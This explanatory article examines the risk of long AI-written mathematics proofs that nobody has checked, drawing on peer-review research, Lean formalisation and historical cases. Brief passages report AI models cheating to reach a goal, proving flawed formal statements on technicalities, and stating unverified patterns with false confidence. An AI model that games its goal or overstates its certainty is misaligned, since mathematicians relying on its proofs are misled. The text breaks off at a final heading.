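# Unverified AI-generated mathematics papers: the risk of proofs no human reads

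## How mathematicians decide that a proof is right

An AI-generated mathematics paper is one whose proofs were written wholly or largely by an AI model. By 2026, such models could produce proofs of a hundred pages or more at little cost. Some of the people who post these papers are non-specialist authors, who have no research training in the field their proof belongs to. Others have the training but have produced more pages than they or anyone else could read. As a result, there are more and more unread proofs, meaning proofs that no human has followed from beginning to end. Some are correct and some are not, and it is hard to tell which from the look of the text. How much harm they can do depends on how mathematicians told correct proofs from incorrect ones before AI, and that process was looser than most outsiders suppose.

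### Theorems and informal proofs

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. Before anyone proves it, it is a conjecture. For example, here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2s and 2t for some whole numbers s and t. Their sum is 2s + 2t = 2(s + t), which is also twice a whole number. This proof is informal, meaning that it is written in ordinary mathematical prose and leaves routine steps to the reader.

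Each line of a proof depends on earlier ones, so a single error can ruin everything that follows. Suppose a and b are equal and not zero. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². Factoring both sides gives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b), and cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1. Every step is sound except the cancellation, which divides by zero. In a long paper, a similar error on page 12 may invalidate the main theorem on page 90. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, observe that one misplaced sign can invalidate a lengthy argument, but that a proof with a clear strategy is more likely to be repairable.

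Research papers leave out far more than the example above does. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors and publishers of mathematics journals and collected about a hundred technical referee reports. He explains that authors skip steps on purpose, with phrases like "it is easy to see that", because a fully detailed proof would be too long for anyone to take in. Errors tend to be in the skipped steps, where the author has missed them too. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, the referee Nick Katz spent the summer emailing him questions. Wiles could answer nearly all of them easily, but one concerned a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he first heard Wiles lecture on the proof. Repairing the proof took about a year.

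### From preprint to journal

Most mathematicians make a paper public as a preprint, before any journal has looked at it. The main server for mathematics preprints is arXiv, where volunteer moderators who know the subject check submissions quickly. According to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, they check that a submission is in the right subject area and likely to interest professional researchers. If it looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes online. Nobody checks the proofs at this stage. arXiv now limits how many papers one person may submit in a month.

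The author may then send the paper to a journal, where an editor first rejects the hopeless submissions. One editor put these at 70 or 80 percent of submissions, another at 5 percent. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) describes the next step at leading journals, the "quick opinion". The editor asks a senior mathematician whether the result would be important enough to publish if all the proofs were correct. One editor expects this to take one to five minutes. Journals adopted the practice in the early 2000s, when there were too many submissions for the number of experts willing to write full reports. Most rejections are for lack of interest in the result, so a rejection is weak evidence that the paper contains a mistake.

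A referee reads the paper for correctness only after it has received a favourable opinion. The referee, an expert who is usually unpaid and often fairly junior, studies the argument and advises the editor. There is usually just one. The editors whom Greiffenhagen interviewed typically spent eight to ten hours on a paper they refereed, though one recalled spending six weeks on nothing else. They rarely went line by line. A referee identifies the main structure of the argument and works through the steps that seem hard or suspicious. An expert who has tried the problem may open a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing that the difficulty has to be there. Another interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and then "simply believed the second part" because it was plausible.

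Referees read newcomers more closely than authors with a record of sound papers, and they hold authors responsible for any errors. One editor assigned 100 percent of the responsibility to the author and 85 percent to the referee.

Editors interviewed about refereeing said it gives them "a bit of certainty". Refereeing may provide less than that across all journals, because the interviews lean towards higher-ranking ones, and some of the editors thought that lower-ranking journals do hardly any refereeing. Referees seldom find fatal errors. More often they find a gap and ask the author to fill it. Serious mistakes usually come to light later, when someone tries to use the result, so an error in a paper nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely.

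AI undermines the weakest part of this process, the impression a paper makes before anyone has checked it. Experienced mathematicians speak of a proof's "smell", and Klowden and Tao argue that judging by smell used to work reasonably well because people with poor mathematical judgement also produced papers with visible faults. "But AI has broken that signal," Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science for *'Proof by intimidation'*. The hard passages in a human paper also usually contain signs of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which help readers see where to slow down. Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that an AI model can remove these signs. The rule that authors answer for their own proofs gives little protection if the author cannot follow the proof.

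### Formal proofs and Lean

In a formal proof, the author, human or machine, writes the argument in a computer language with fixed rules, and a program checks every step, so no person has to judge which steps are "obvious". Most of the formal proofs discussed in 2026 use Lean, a proof assistant that first appeared in 2013 and combines a language with a checking program. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a way to spare mathematicians the repeated checking of their own work. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library with more than 300,000 definitions, theorems and other entries, so they don't have to define basic concepts such as even numbers themselves.

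Here is the theorem about even numbers in Lean, adapted from a tutorial by Zuse Institute Berlin (2024):

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨s + t, by omega⟩
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the formal statement that for any integers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. The rest is the proof. Mathlib defines an even number as one of the form r + r, so the second line introduces an s with m = s + s, and the third a t with n = t + t. The last line uses s + t as the r for m + n, and an automatic procedure named `omega` does the arithmetic. Lean expands these lines into a fully detailed proof, which the kernel, the small core of the system, accepts or rejects. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean then marks the theorem as unfinished.

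The kernel checks only whether the formal statement has been proved. If a file defined "even" to mean "equal to some integer", every integer would be even, and the kernel would accept a theorem called `even_sum` that had nothing to do with even numbers. People have to judge whether the formal statement expresses what the paper or the famous problem means. This is the question of fidelity, which Lean's reference manual separates from the question of whether the proof is valid.

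Authors can release their Lean files with a result, as a Lean certificate, so that anyone can rerun the check, which takes little computing time. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public comparison of checking programs, the fastest program checked all of Mathlib in 63 seconds. Writing the formal proof was for a long time the laborious part, and in March 2026 Klowden and Tao still estimated that it took five to ten times as much work as writing the informal one. But by September Anthropic's model Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's last theorem in eleven days, largely on its own and in more than thirteen million lines, as Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*.

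### Cheap checks and costly ones

Some results take a form that is easy to check even without Lean. The best recent example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant is a quantity computed from the map's derivatives. If it is nowhere zero, the map can be undone in a small neighbourhood of each point, meaning that different inputs near that point give different outputs. The conjecture was that such a map can be undone everywhere by another polynomial map.

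On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on X that this is false. In the post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces, Alpöge credited the AI model Claude Fable and gave the map in full. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader has two things to confirm. One is that the determinant is a non-zero constant, and a short calculation gives −2. The other takes only fractions. At the point (0, 0, −1/4) the map gives P = −1/4 and Q = R = 0. Now try (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then

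P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Q = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) maps to the same output. Because three different inputs share that output, the map has no inverse, and the conjecture fails in three dimensions and in every higher dimension. It remains open in two dimensions.

Finding the map was hard, but checking it does not require repeating the search. Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new, counted 1,299 equations that must all hold for the determinant to be constant, against 120 free coefficients in a general polynomial of that degree, and thought a brute-force search very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result in the proof assistant Isabelle in an entry dated the day of the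 announcement. Lean checks appeared the same day, so nobody had to trust Alpöge or the model to accept the result.

A sceptic usually can't test a theorem about all objects of some kind by substituting numbers at a single point, so the reader of a 150-page informal proof has to follow the argument. One referee in Greiffenhagen's collection needed several months for 53 dense pages. Papers in some fields now routinely pass a hundred pages, and Klowden and Tao write that, except for the most prominent results, proofs are not always checked carefully line by line. A computer can check millions of lines of Lean, but a long proof in prose is slow to check, and AI models write proofs in prose unless asked for something else.

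### Wrong, unchecked, or checked and not understood

People often have different worries about AI-written proofs. The simplest is that a proof may be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found an error in it eleven years later. The theorem was true, and later mathematicians proved it by other means, so an error in a proof does not show that its conclusion is false.

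Nobody can yet say whether an unchecked proof is right or wrong. Tao describes an online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. He thinks many are likely to be correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to vouch for them, and several people who submitted proofs have said they are not qualified to do so. Such proofs still need a competent reader or a formal version.

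Neither of those guarantees that somebody understands why the theorem is true. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked Lean users to verify a theorem of his own that he still had doubts about. Johan Commelin led the team that completed the verification in 2022. According to slides from a 2026 talk on Lean, the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze, who had devised the argument, could still explain it. When an AI model devises a proof, there may be nobody who can explain it, and that work has to start after the proof has been checked.

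This happened on a small scale with the Jacobian counterexample. Once the arithmetic was beyond dispute, mathematicians worked out where the three inputs come from. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways. Tao rebuilt the whole example from that idea on his blog, What's new, but at one step he could only verify by calculation that the construction works, and he said he had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

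## Long proofs before AI: simple groups, sphere packing and abc

Mathematicians relied on unread proofs long before AI models wrote any. Whether this is a reason not to worry about AI-generated proofs depends on what happened to the earlier ones.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which any two combine to give another and each has an inverse that undoes it. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. By the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite classes or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

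The proof goes by cases, as Solomon, one of its contributors, explains in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2018). It starts with a finite simple group G and assumes that any smaller simple groups inside G are already on the list. It then classifies G as small or large and as odd or even, in technical senses of those words, and shows in each of the four cases that G is on the list too. If the argument for one case is incomplete, the list may be missing a group.

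Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, told a congress in 1978 that the theorem was "almost proved". In that lecture, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (Gorenstein, 1978), he expected the proof to fill at least 5,000 journal pages, of which perhaps 80 percent existed. Aschbacher, in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, dated the proof's completion to the summer of 1980, when at least a thousand pages were still unpublished. The public announcement came in 1983. Scientific American later put the full proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, scattered over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Some of those articles cited others that were never published. Referees read individual papers, but Fukui notes that none read the whole proof.

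The weak point was the small even case, known as the quasithin case. Geoffrey Mason announced a solution around 1980 in a manuscript of some 800 pages but never published it. A few people received copies slowly, section by section, and years passed before anyone realised that the argument was incomplete. Ronan, in *The Classification*, describes the "awkward gap" it left when others began to revise the whole proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. Aschbacher wrote that year, in an article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, that mathematicians had found other gaps over the previous twenty years but had eliminated most of them quickly.

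For more than twenty years, group theorists relied on the classification while one of its four cases, the quasithin case, had a gap. Aschbacher observed that the classification had helped them solve virtually all the major problems about finite groups that were open before 1980. Their results held because the quasithin case turned out to contain no new group. If it had contained one, they would have had to recheck every paper that used the list.

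A second, more orderly proof is still unfinished. Gorenstein and Richard Lyons began planning it in 1981, and Ronald Solomon joined them the next year. By 2018 they expected twelve volumes and hoped to finish in 2023. That year, eight volumes were out and a ninth was with the publisher, according to Texas State University's *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2023). The new series will use Aschbacher and Smith's quasithin theorem without reproving it. Researchers have also checked parts of the classification with proof assistants. In 2012 a team used Coq to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, a cornerstone of the classification which shows that only the most elementary simple groups can have odd size. A Lean version, *odd-order* (2026), followed in July 2026. Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, describes Lean work meant to lead to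 the entire classification.

### Sphere packing and Flyspeck

According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the usual pyramid of oranges on a market stall, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. The argument in the text depended on the computation being correct.

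Hales submitted his sphere-packing proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, which appointed a panel of referees. After years of work, the referees reported that they were "99% certain" of the proof but could not check all the computations. They had found no fatal error, but they had run out of ways to continue. The *Annals* published the main paper in 2005 with the referees' caveat attached.

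In 2003, with the review stalled, Hales launched Flyspeck, a project to formalise the entire proof, including both the written argument and the computer calculations. The project finished in August 2014, sixteen years after he announced the proof, and the Flyspeck paper appeared in 2017. Fukui calls this the first time a machine certified a proof that referees could not.

Formalising proofs has since become much faster. Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, and mathematicians soon accepted the proof. A team began to formalise it in Lean in 2024. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, the AI system Gauss then helped to complete the remaining steps in five days. Comparing this with Flyspeck's eleven years slightly overstates the AI's speed, because people had already written a detailed plan of the formal proof and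 translated part of it.

### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. Usually c is smaller than this product, but here it is much larger, because 125 = 5³ and 128 = 2⁷ repeat primes that the product includes only once. The conjecture is that such cases are rare, in the sense that for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many triples have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

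In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers that claimed a proof of the abc conjecture, based on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). According to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*, the number theorist Ivan Fesenko downloaded the papers at once and found them "impossible to understand", as did the people whose expertise was closest to Mochizuki's.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, sketches a simplified version of the idea. He takes two copies of the whole numbers and matches each x in one with xᴺ in the other. This matching respects multiplication, because (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. If the size h of a number is its logarithm, taking the Nth power turns h into Nh. IUT is supposed to show that, for the quantity that matters in the abc problem, Nh and h differ by at most some small error E. Then (N − 1)h ≤ E, which gives the kind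 of upper bound on h that the conjecture needs.

The proof depends on a legitimate comparison of the two copies, which takes place in Corollary 3.12. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported in 2018 that this step had a gap no small modification could repair. Mochizuki answered that they had misread the theory and that their simplified version left out essential constructions. James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, has come to share Scholze and Stix's doubts. In a comment on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, a 2025 post by the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit, Boyd compares the theory to a faulty equation whose two sides are on separate computers, so that neither computer reports an error until someone puts both sides on the same machine.

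The papers nevertheless appeared in 2021 in a journal of Mochizuki's own institute. He was the journal's chief editor, though a special committee that excluded him made the decision. Publication changed few minds. Woit (2021), in *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, wrote that the only people who still believed in the proof were a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argued that Mochizuki's proof was incomplete, that Scholze and Stix were also mistaken, and that his own theory supplied what was missing. Mochizuki and Scholze both reject this, and the experts Woit consulted were pessimistic about it.

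Two groups are now trying to put the argument into Lean. By April 2026, Mochizuki's group had reached what he called the early "skeletal" portion of the first of five stages. He considers the logic of the theory simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. The other group, Project LANA, began work in the autumn of 2023. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (2026) lists five core members, including Johan Commelin, who led the team that verified Scholze's theorem, and Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki. In July 2026 the project released an interim report, summarised in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Many members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. They could not say whether the proof has a gap or whether they do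 not yet understand it well enough, and the project suspended judgement.

Lean may never end this dispute, for a reason Timothy Chow gave in the discussion on Woit's blog. If the proof is correct, someone who understands it and knows Lean can formalise it, which would settle the matter. If it is wrong and Mochizuki does not admit this, he can blame every failed attempt on the people who made it or on Lean. A proof assistant cannot show that a given text fails to prove a true statement. A formal disproof of the abc conjecture would refute him, but hardly anyone expects the conjecture to be false.

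A proof other than Mochizuki's may settle the conjecture itself. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had released a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis less than three weeks earlier, announced that he and a colleague had proved abc and a list of other famous conjectures, working "heavily heavily" with Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that he promised the proofs soon. The release so far consists of 41 Lean files that contain only statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof (Hunt, *Levent Alpöge*, 2026). If the proof of abc arrives and passes the check, abc will be a theorem, but by Chow's reasoning people could still argue about whether Mochizuki had proved it first.

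### Voevodsky's own errors

Mochizuki has defended his proof for fourteen years. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, came to accept that two of his papers contained serious errors. Years after publishing one, he discovered that a key lemma was wrong. He wrote the other with Mikhail Kapranov in 1989 and published it in 1991, and its main result was false. Carlos Simpson published an argument against that result in 1998, but Voevodsky, by his own account, accepted the argument only in 2013.

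These papers were well known, but most readers took the results and skipped the part where the mistakes were. Fukui reports Voevodsky's explanation that no one checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Voevodsky concluded that only computers could guarantee correctness on a large scale, and he devoted his last years to new foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

### Whether AI changes anything

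The reply that unread proofs are nothing new has some merit. Fukui cites the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, who wrote that many papers in refereed journals, and he thought most, are not really refereed. Group theorists used the classification of finite simple groups for two decades before it was complete, without disaster. In *Big mathematics* (2026), the historian Volker Remmert and the group theorist Rebecca Waldecker treat trust and consensus as part of how such a large collaborative proof works. On this view, mathematicians will use a 150-page AI-written proof with caution until someone reads it, as they have used other unread proofs.

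But people who trusted the classification were trusting particular mathematicians, and a doubter could write to them. In 2008 someone on a mailing list asked about possible gaps in the proof. Baldwin (2008), in *finite simple groups*, passed the question to Smith, who had closed the last known gap. Smith replied that he knew of no rumour of a new class of groups and that he was in regular contact with Aschbacher, Solomon and Lyons. "DL", a mathematician who comments on Woit's blog, reports having pointed out eight to ten serious errors in about ten years. Typically the author spent a couple of days believing that DL had misunderstood, then agreed that there was a gap, tried for a couple of months to fix it, and withdrew the claim. A non-specialist who posts an AI model's proof can pass a reader's question to the model, but cannot judge whether the answer repairs the proof.

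Expert authors are not a complete safeguard either. Mochizuki has answered questions for years without convincing most of his critics, and Voevodsky's reputation kept readers from looking closely at his work. A proof from an unknown author with an AI model may be safer in that respect, since nobody is inclined to take it on trust. But this helps only if somebody reads the proof, and a busy expert who distrusts a manuscript is more likely to ignore it.

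The difference in numbers seems to me harder to answer than the difference in authorship.

Each of the old cases took a great deal of expert time. Flyspeck took eleven years. Project LANA, with five core members and about seven junior ones, could not settle one step after almost three years. Mathematicians could spend that much time because there were only a few such proofs, each of a famous statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), only around 45 percent came with any Lean code, and nobody can assemble a dozen specialists to check each of the rest.

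## A psychiatrist's sixty-page proof about magic squares

An unknown author with a long proof is even less likely to find a dozen specialists to read it. In 2026 Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who assesses and treats offenders, submitted a paper of about sixty pages to a number theory journal, claiming to settle a well-known problem about magic squares. He found a gap in the proof himself while formalising it in Lean, and he published an account of what had happened in November 2026.

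### The problem

In a magic square, every row, every column and both diagonals have the same sum. For example, in the square with rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, every line adds up to 15. The problem is whether a 3×3 magic square can consist of nine different positive square numbers, such as 1, 4, 9 and 16.

Suppose such a square has the number e in the centre and the common sum S. The middle row, the middle column and the two diagonals together add up to 4S, and they include each outer number once and the centre four times. All nine numbers add up to 3S, so 4S = 3S + 3e, which gives S = 3e. Any two numbers on opposite sides of the centre must therefore add up to 2e.

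If the centre is a square m², there must be four different pairs of squares that each add up to 2m². This much is possible. For m = 65, the total has to be 8,450, and

13² + 91² = 23² + 89² = 35² + 85² = 47² + 79² = 8,450.

With 65² in the middle and these pairs opposite each other, the four lines through the centre all have the same sum. The top and bottom rows and the left and right columns must also have that sum, but no arrangement of these eight numbers achieves this. Nobody has found a centre for which all eight lines have the same sum, or proved that there is none.

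Other sizes are easier. The numbers in a 2×2 magic square must all be equal, so no 2×2 magic square has distinct entries. Leonhard Euler sent Joseph-Louis Lagrange a 4×4 magic square of squares in 1770, and Rome and Yamagishi proved in *On the existence of magic squares of powers* (2024) that such squares exist in every size from 4×4 up. Martin LaBar posed the 3×3 problem in 1984, and the mathematics writer Martin Gardner made it famous in 1996 by offering $100 for a solution. It was still open in September 2026, according to *The algebraic geometry of 3-by-3 magic squares of squares* (2026), which mentions prizes of up to €1,500 and a bottle of champagne for related problems.

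### The reviewer's advice

The question is easy to understand and attracts many claimed solutions. Two earlier papers announced proofs that no such square exists, but neither settled the question. They were *On the 3×3 magic square constructed with nine distinct square numbers* (Ferreira, 2015) and *On Arithmetic Progressions and a Proof of the Nonexistence of Magic Squares* (Hill, 2025), which came a few months before Fukui submitted his proof.

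The journal returned Fukui's paper without a full review. In a short note, a reviewer who had not looked for an error explained that nearly every claimed proof of this problem turns out to have a well-hidden flaw, that Fukui's was very unlikely to be different, and that hardly any number theorist would volunteer to search so long a manuscript for one. As Fukui points out, the reviewer was predicting a flaw based on earlier attempts. This was also a sensible way to save expert time, since a referee can spend months on a paper of that length.

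The reviewer added that if Fukui truly believed the argument, he should formalise it in Lean, which AI coding agents would make feasible, and publish the formal proof before submitting the paper anywhere else. Mathematicians had already used AI to formalise their own work. For *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets* (2025), Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon had ChatGPT write a Lean proof of their counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. They had discovered that someone had published a different counterexample decades before Erdős posed the problem, and wanted to be sure that such an odd oversight was real.

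Fukui had never written a line of Lean. He spent the following months on the formalisation, with AI agents doing most of the typing. He counted a result only if its proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

### Where the proof stopped

Fukui argued by induction, a method in which one settles the smallest cases and then shows that each further case follows from earlier ones. He sorted the possible magic squares by k, the number of different primes, such as 5, 13 and 17, that divide the entries and leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. These primes determine how many pairs a centre has. The centre 5² has one pair, 1² + 7² = 2 × 5², while 65², where 65 = 5 × 13, has four.

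Lean accepted Fukui's proof for k up to 2. The case k = 2 used an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation. This one has only finitely many solutions in fractions, so an author can deal with them one at a time. But Fukui could not get the general step, from smaller k to larger, through Lean.

In the manuscript, that step depended on discriminants. The discriminant of a quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0 is b² − 4ac, and if a, b and c are fractions, the equation has a solution in fractions only when the discriminant is the square of a fraction. Fukui's discriminants were polynomials, so their values depended on the numbers substituted into them. He had argued that none of them was the square of another polynomial, but he needed to show that their values were never squares of fractions.

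A polynomial that is not the square of another polynomial can still have values that are squares. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but it equals 1² at t = 0 and (5/4)² at t = 3/4. There can be infinitely many such exceptions even among whole numbers. The polynomial 2t² + 1 is not a square either, but its value is a square for infinitely many whole numbers t, including 2, 12 and 70, where it equals 3², 17² and 99².

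In prose, Fukui had passed from one claim to the other without noticing. In Lean, he had to write down the claim that the next step used, and he then saw that nothing in the sixty pages proved it. He made it a hypothesis of the final theorem, so Lean has verified only that if this claim is true, no 3×3 magic square of squares exists. Fukui stresses that Lean made him state the missing claim but did not find the gap as a referee would find an error. He had to work out where the manuscript had skipped the claim.

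The claim may still be true, and anyone who wants to continue can start from this one hypothesis instead of from the beginning of the proof. Fukui also concludes that he can no longer blame his proof's failure on being an outsider, since the kernel would have rejected the same step from anyone. But he concedes that people still decide whose files to check and whose work to build on.

Fukui tells the story to support his view that machine checks should replace part of refereeing. He is the only witness to most of it, but people rarely invent their own failures in such technical detail. He does not say how much of the original sixty pages an AI model wrote, so the case is better evidence about checking a long proof than about how often AI models make this kind of mistake.

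### What can go wrong with a beginner's Lean proof

Lean helped Fukui because he was strict about what counted as a proof. In February 2026 Tao warned that a Lean certificate written by an AI model without supervision from a Lean expert may be worthless. The files may add axioms beyond the standard three, and so assume something that needs proof. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that lets the model prove it on a technicality. Fukui's rule dealt with the axioms. For the statement, authors who work on magic squares can use one from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems written in Lean.

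A public claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, shows why the statement needs a separate check. A famous problem asks whether the equations' solutions always remain smooth. David Budden, once associated with DeepMind, bet that he would upload a solution during 2025. In January, Freeman (2026) opened a discussion, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, on the Lean community's chat server. Participants reported that Budden's first Lean files did not compile and that the only file that did was far from a complete proof.

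They also looked at the formal statement that Budden said he was using, which came from other people's public repository. The statement allowed the region containing the fluid to be empty, so that every condition on the fluid would hold automatically. Within four hours a participant, Mirek Olšák, had used this and other flaws to write a joke "solution" of the whole problem that Lean accepted. An author who could not read the formal statement might have mistaken such a file for a real solution.

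### Why the author cannot simply read the proof

Authors could instead read the model's output before posting it, but this is much harder for a non-specialist than it sounds.

In August 2026, Jaideep Sai Padhi of Purdue University reported solving five problems posed by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators, in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026). Padhi's mathematical training was a single university course in multivariable calculus. He chose the problems, ran the computations and looked for errors, and Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and computer code. Padhi writes that Claude's failures took the form of "fluent, plausible, incorrect output", and that a subtly wrong reduction looked exactly like a correct one.

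Errors in AI-written proofs, like those in human ones, tend to be in the skipped steps. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs AI proof checkers to reject phrases such as "clearly" and "by a standard argument" as justification, and to look for theorems applied without confirming that their conditions hold. An expert often knows the standard arguments well enough to tell which of these steps need attention, but a non-specialist doesn't.

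Even experts miss such errors. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, describes one in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a July 2026 post. He read a PDF written by an AI model without noticing that it described a standard construction wrongly. An AI model then found the error and produced a counterexample to the faulty passage, and Buzzard corrected the PDF. A non-specialist who received the same counterexample might not have known whether it ruined the proof or required only a small repair.

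The reader of a proof also has to confirm that each cited theorem exists, that it states what the proof needs and that its conditions hold in the case at hand. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) instructs its grader to penalise a proof for citing theorems that a search does not quickly find. It also instructs the grader to assume that a model that skips a "trivial" step cannot derive it. A non-specialist could reasonably adopt that rule, but it only identifies gaps, which someone still has to fill.

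*Long runs of integers with small prime factors and the divisor function* (2026) shows what a proper check involves. In September its author gave Claude Fable 5.1 a problem about long runs of consecutive numbers with only small prime factors. He checked the resulting proof line by line, rewrote it in his own notation, filled in details and verified the outside results it used. The model also produced a second argument, which he did not use or claim was correct because he had not verified it in detail. A non-specialist would have had trouble deciding which argument to keep.

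### Asking the model to check itself

Many authors who cannot check a proof ask a model to do it. Liam Price, an amateur who works on the problems Paul Erdős left behind, gives a chatbot's solution to a fresh copy of the same chatbot and asks it to look for errors, then repeats this until he has something workable. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that many mathematicians now check their own writing this way, but that the models still miss many errors and report some that do not exist.

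A copy of the model may make the same mistake as the original. In Padhi's long conversations with Claude, it would propose a way to reduce a problem to a simpler one, run into an obstacle, and then propose another reduction that had the same obstacle in different notation. This could go on for hours. Padhi stopped it by asking what would show each new proposal to be wrong. He also found that Claude reported a pattern confirmed for five values as confidently as an identity it had verified symbolically, and one such pattern failed at the sixth value.

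An author who objects to a step may therefore receive a new justification that sounds better but is no more correct. To recognise this, the author has to understand the step, which they had hoped to leave to the model.

Even an expert can struggle to follow a badly organised proof. In *Even more on AI and math*, a theoretical computer scientist describes receiving a seven-page ChatGPT proof for a problo he had first posed in 2015, in his own research area. The proof was superficially well written, but he could not keep all its notation in his head or see the intuition behind it. He and a colleague had the AI search it for faults, and it found none. He thought the proof was probably correct, but he found it easier to prove the result himself, in two pages.

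### How errors add up over a hundred pages

Suppose a proof has 1,500 steps, perhaps fifteen on each of a hundred pages. Suppose also that each step is right with probability 99.9 percent, whatever happens at the others. Then the probability that all of them are right is

0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22.

If 999 out of 1,000 steps are sound on average, a proof with about 1,500 steps has only about a 22 percent chance of being free of errors. A ten-page proof of the same quality, with 150 steps, has about an 86 percent chance. For the longer proof to have a 95 percent chance, the error rate would have to fall to about one step in 29,000.

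Spot checks do not help much. If exactly one of the 1,500 steps is wrong, an author who checks 100 at random and judges each one correctly has a one-in-fifteen chance of finding it.

These numbers are illustrative, and the assumption that errors are independent is certainly false. A model that has misread a definition may repeat the mistake throughout a proof. Errors then cluster, so more proofs have none at the same average error rate. If the steps were right or wrong in blocks of fifteen, with each block right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance of an error-free proof would be about 90 percent.

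But errors are also more common where the mathematics is hardest, so a high average accuracy per step is misleading. A proof may have 1,499 routine steps that are almost certainly right and one that has at most a 50% chance of being right. A model told to reach a particular conclusion has to get past that step somehow, and Tao told Live Science that AI models with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". If the theorem is false, any proof of it must contain at least one wrong step, however reliable the model usually is. The gap in Fukui's proof was in the general step of the induction, after the small cases had worked.

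Some errors are also easy to repair, so 22 percent is not the chance that the theorem, or even the main idea of the proof, is right. To find out how often complete AI-written proofs are correct, experts have to grade them.

### Padhi's checks

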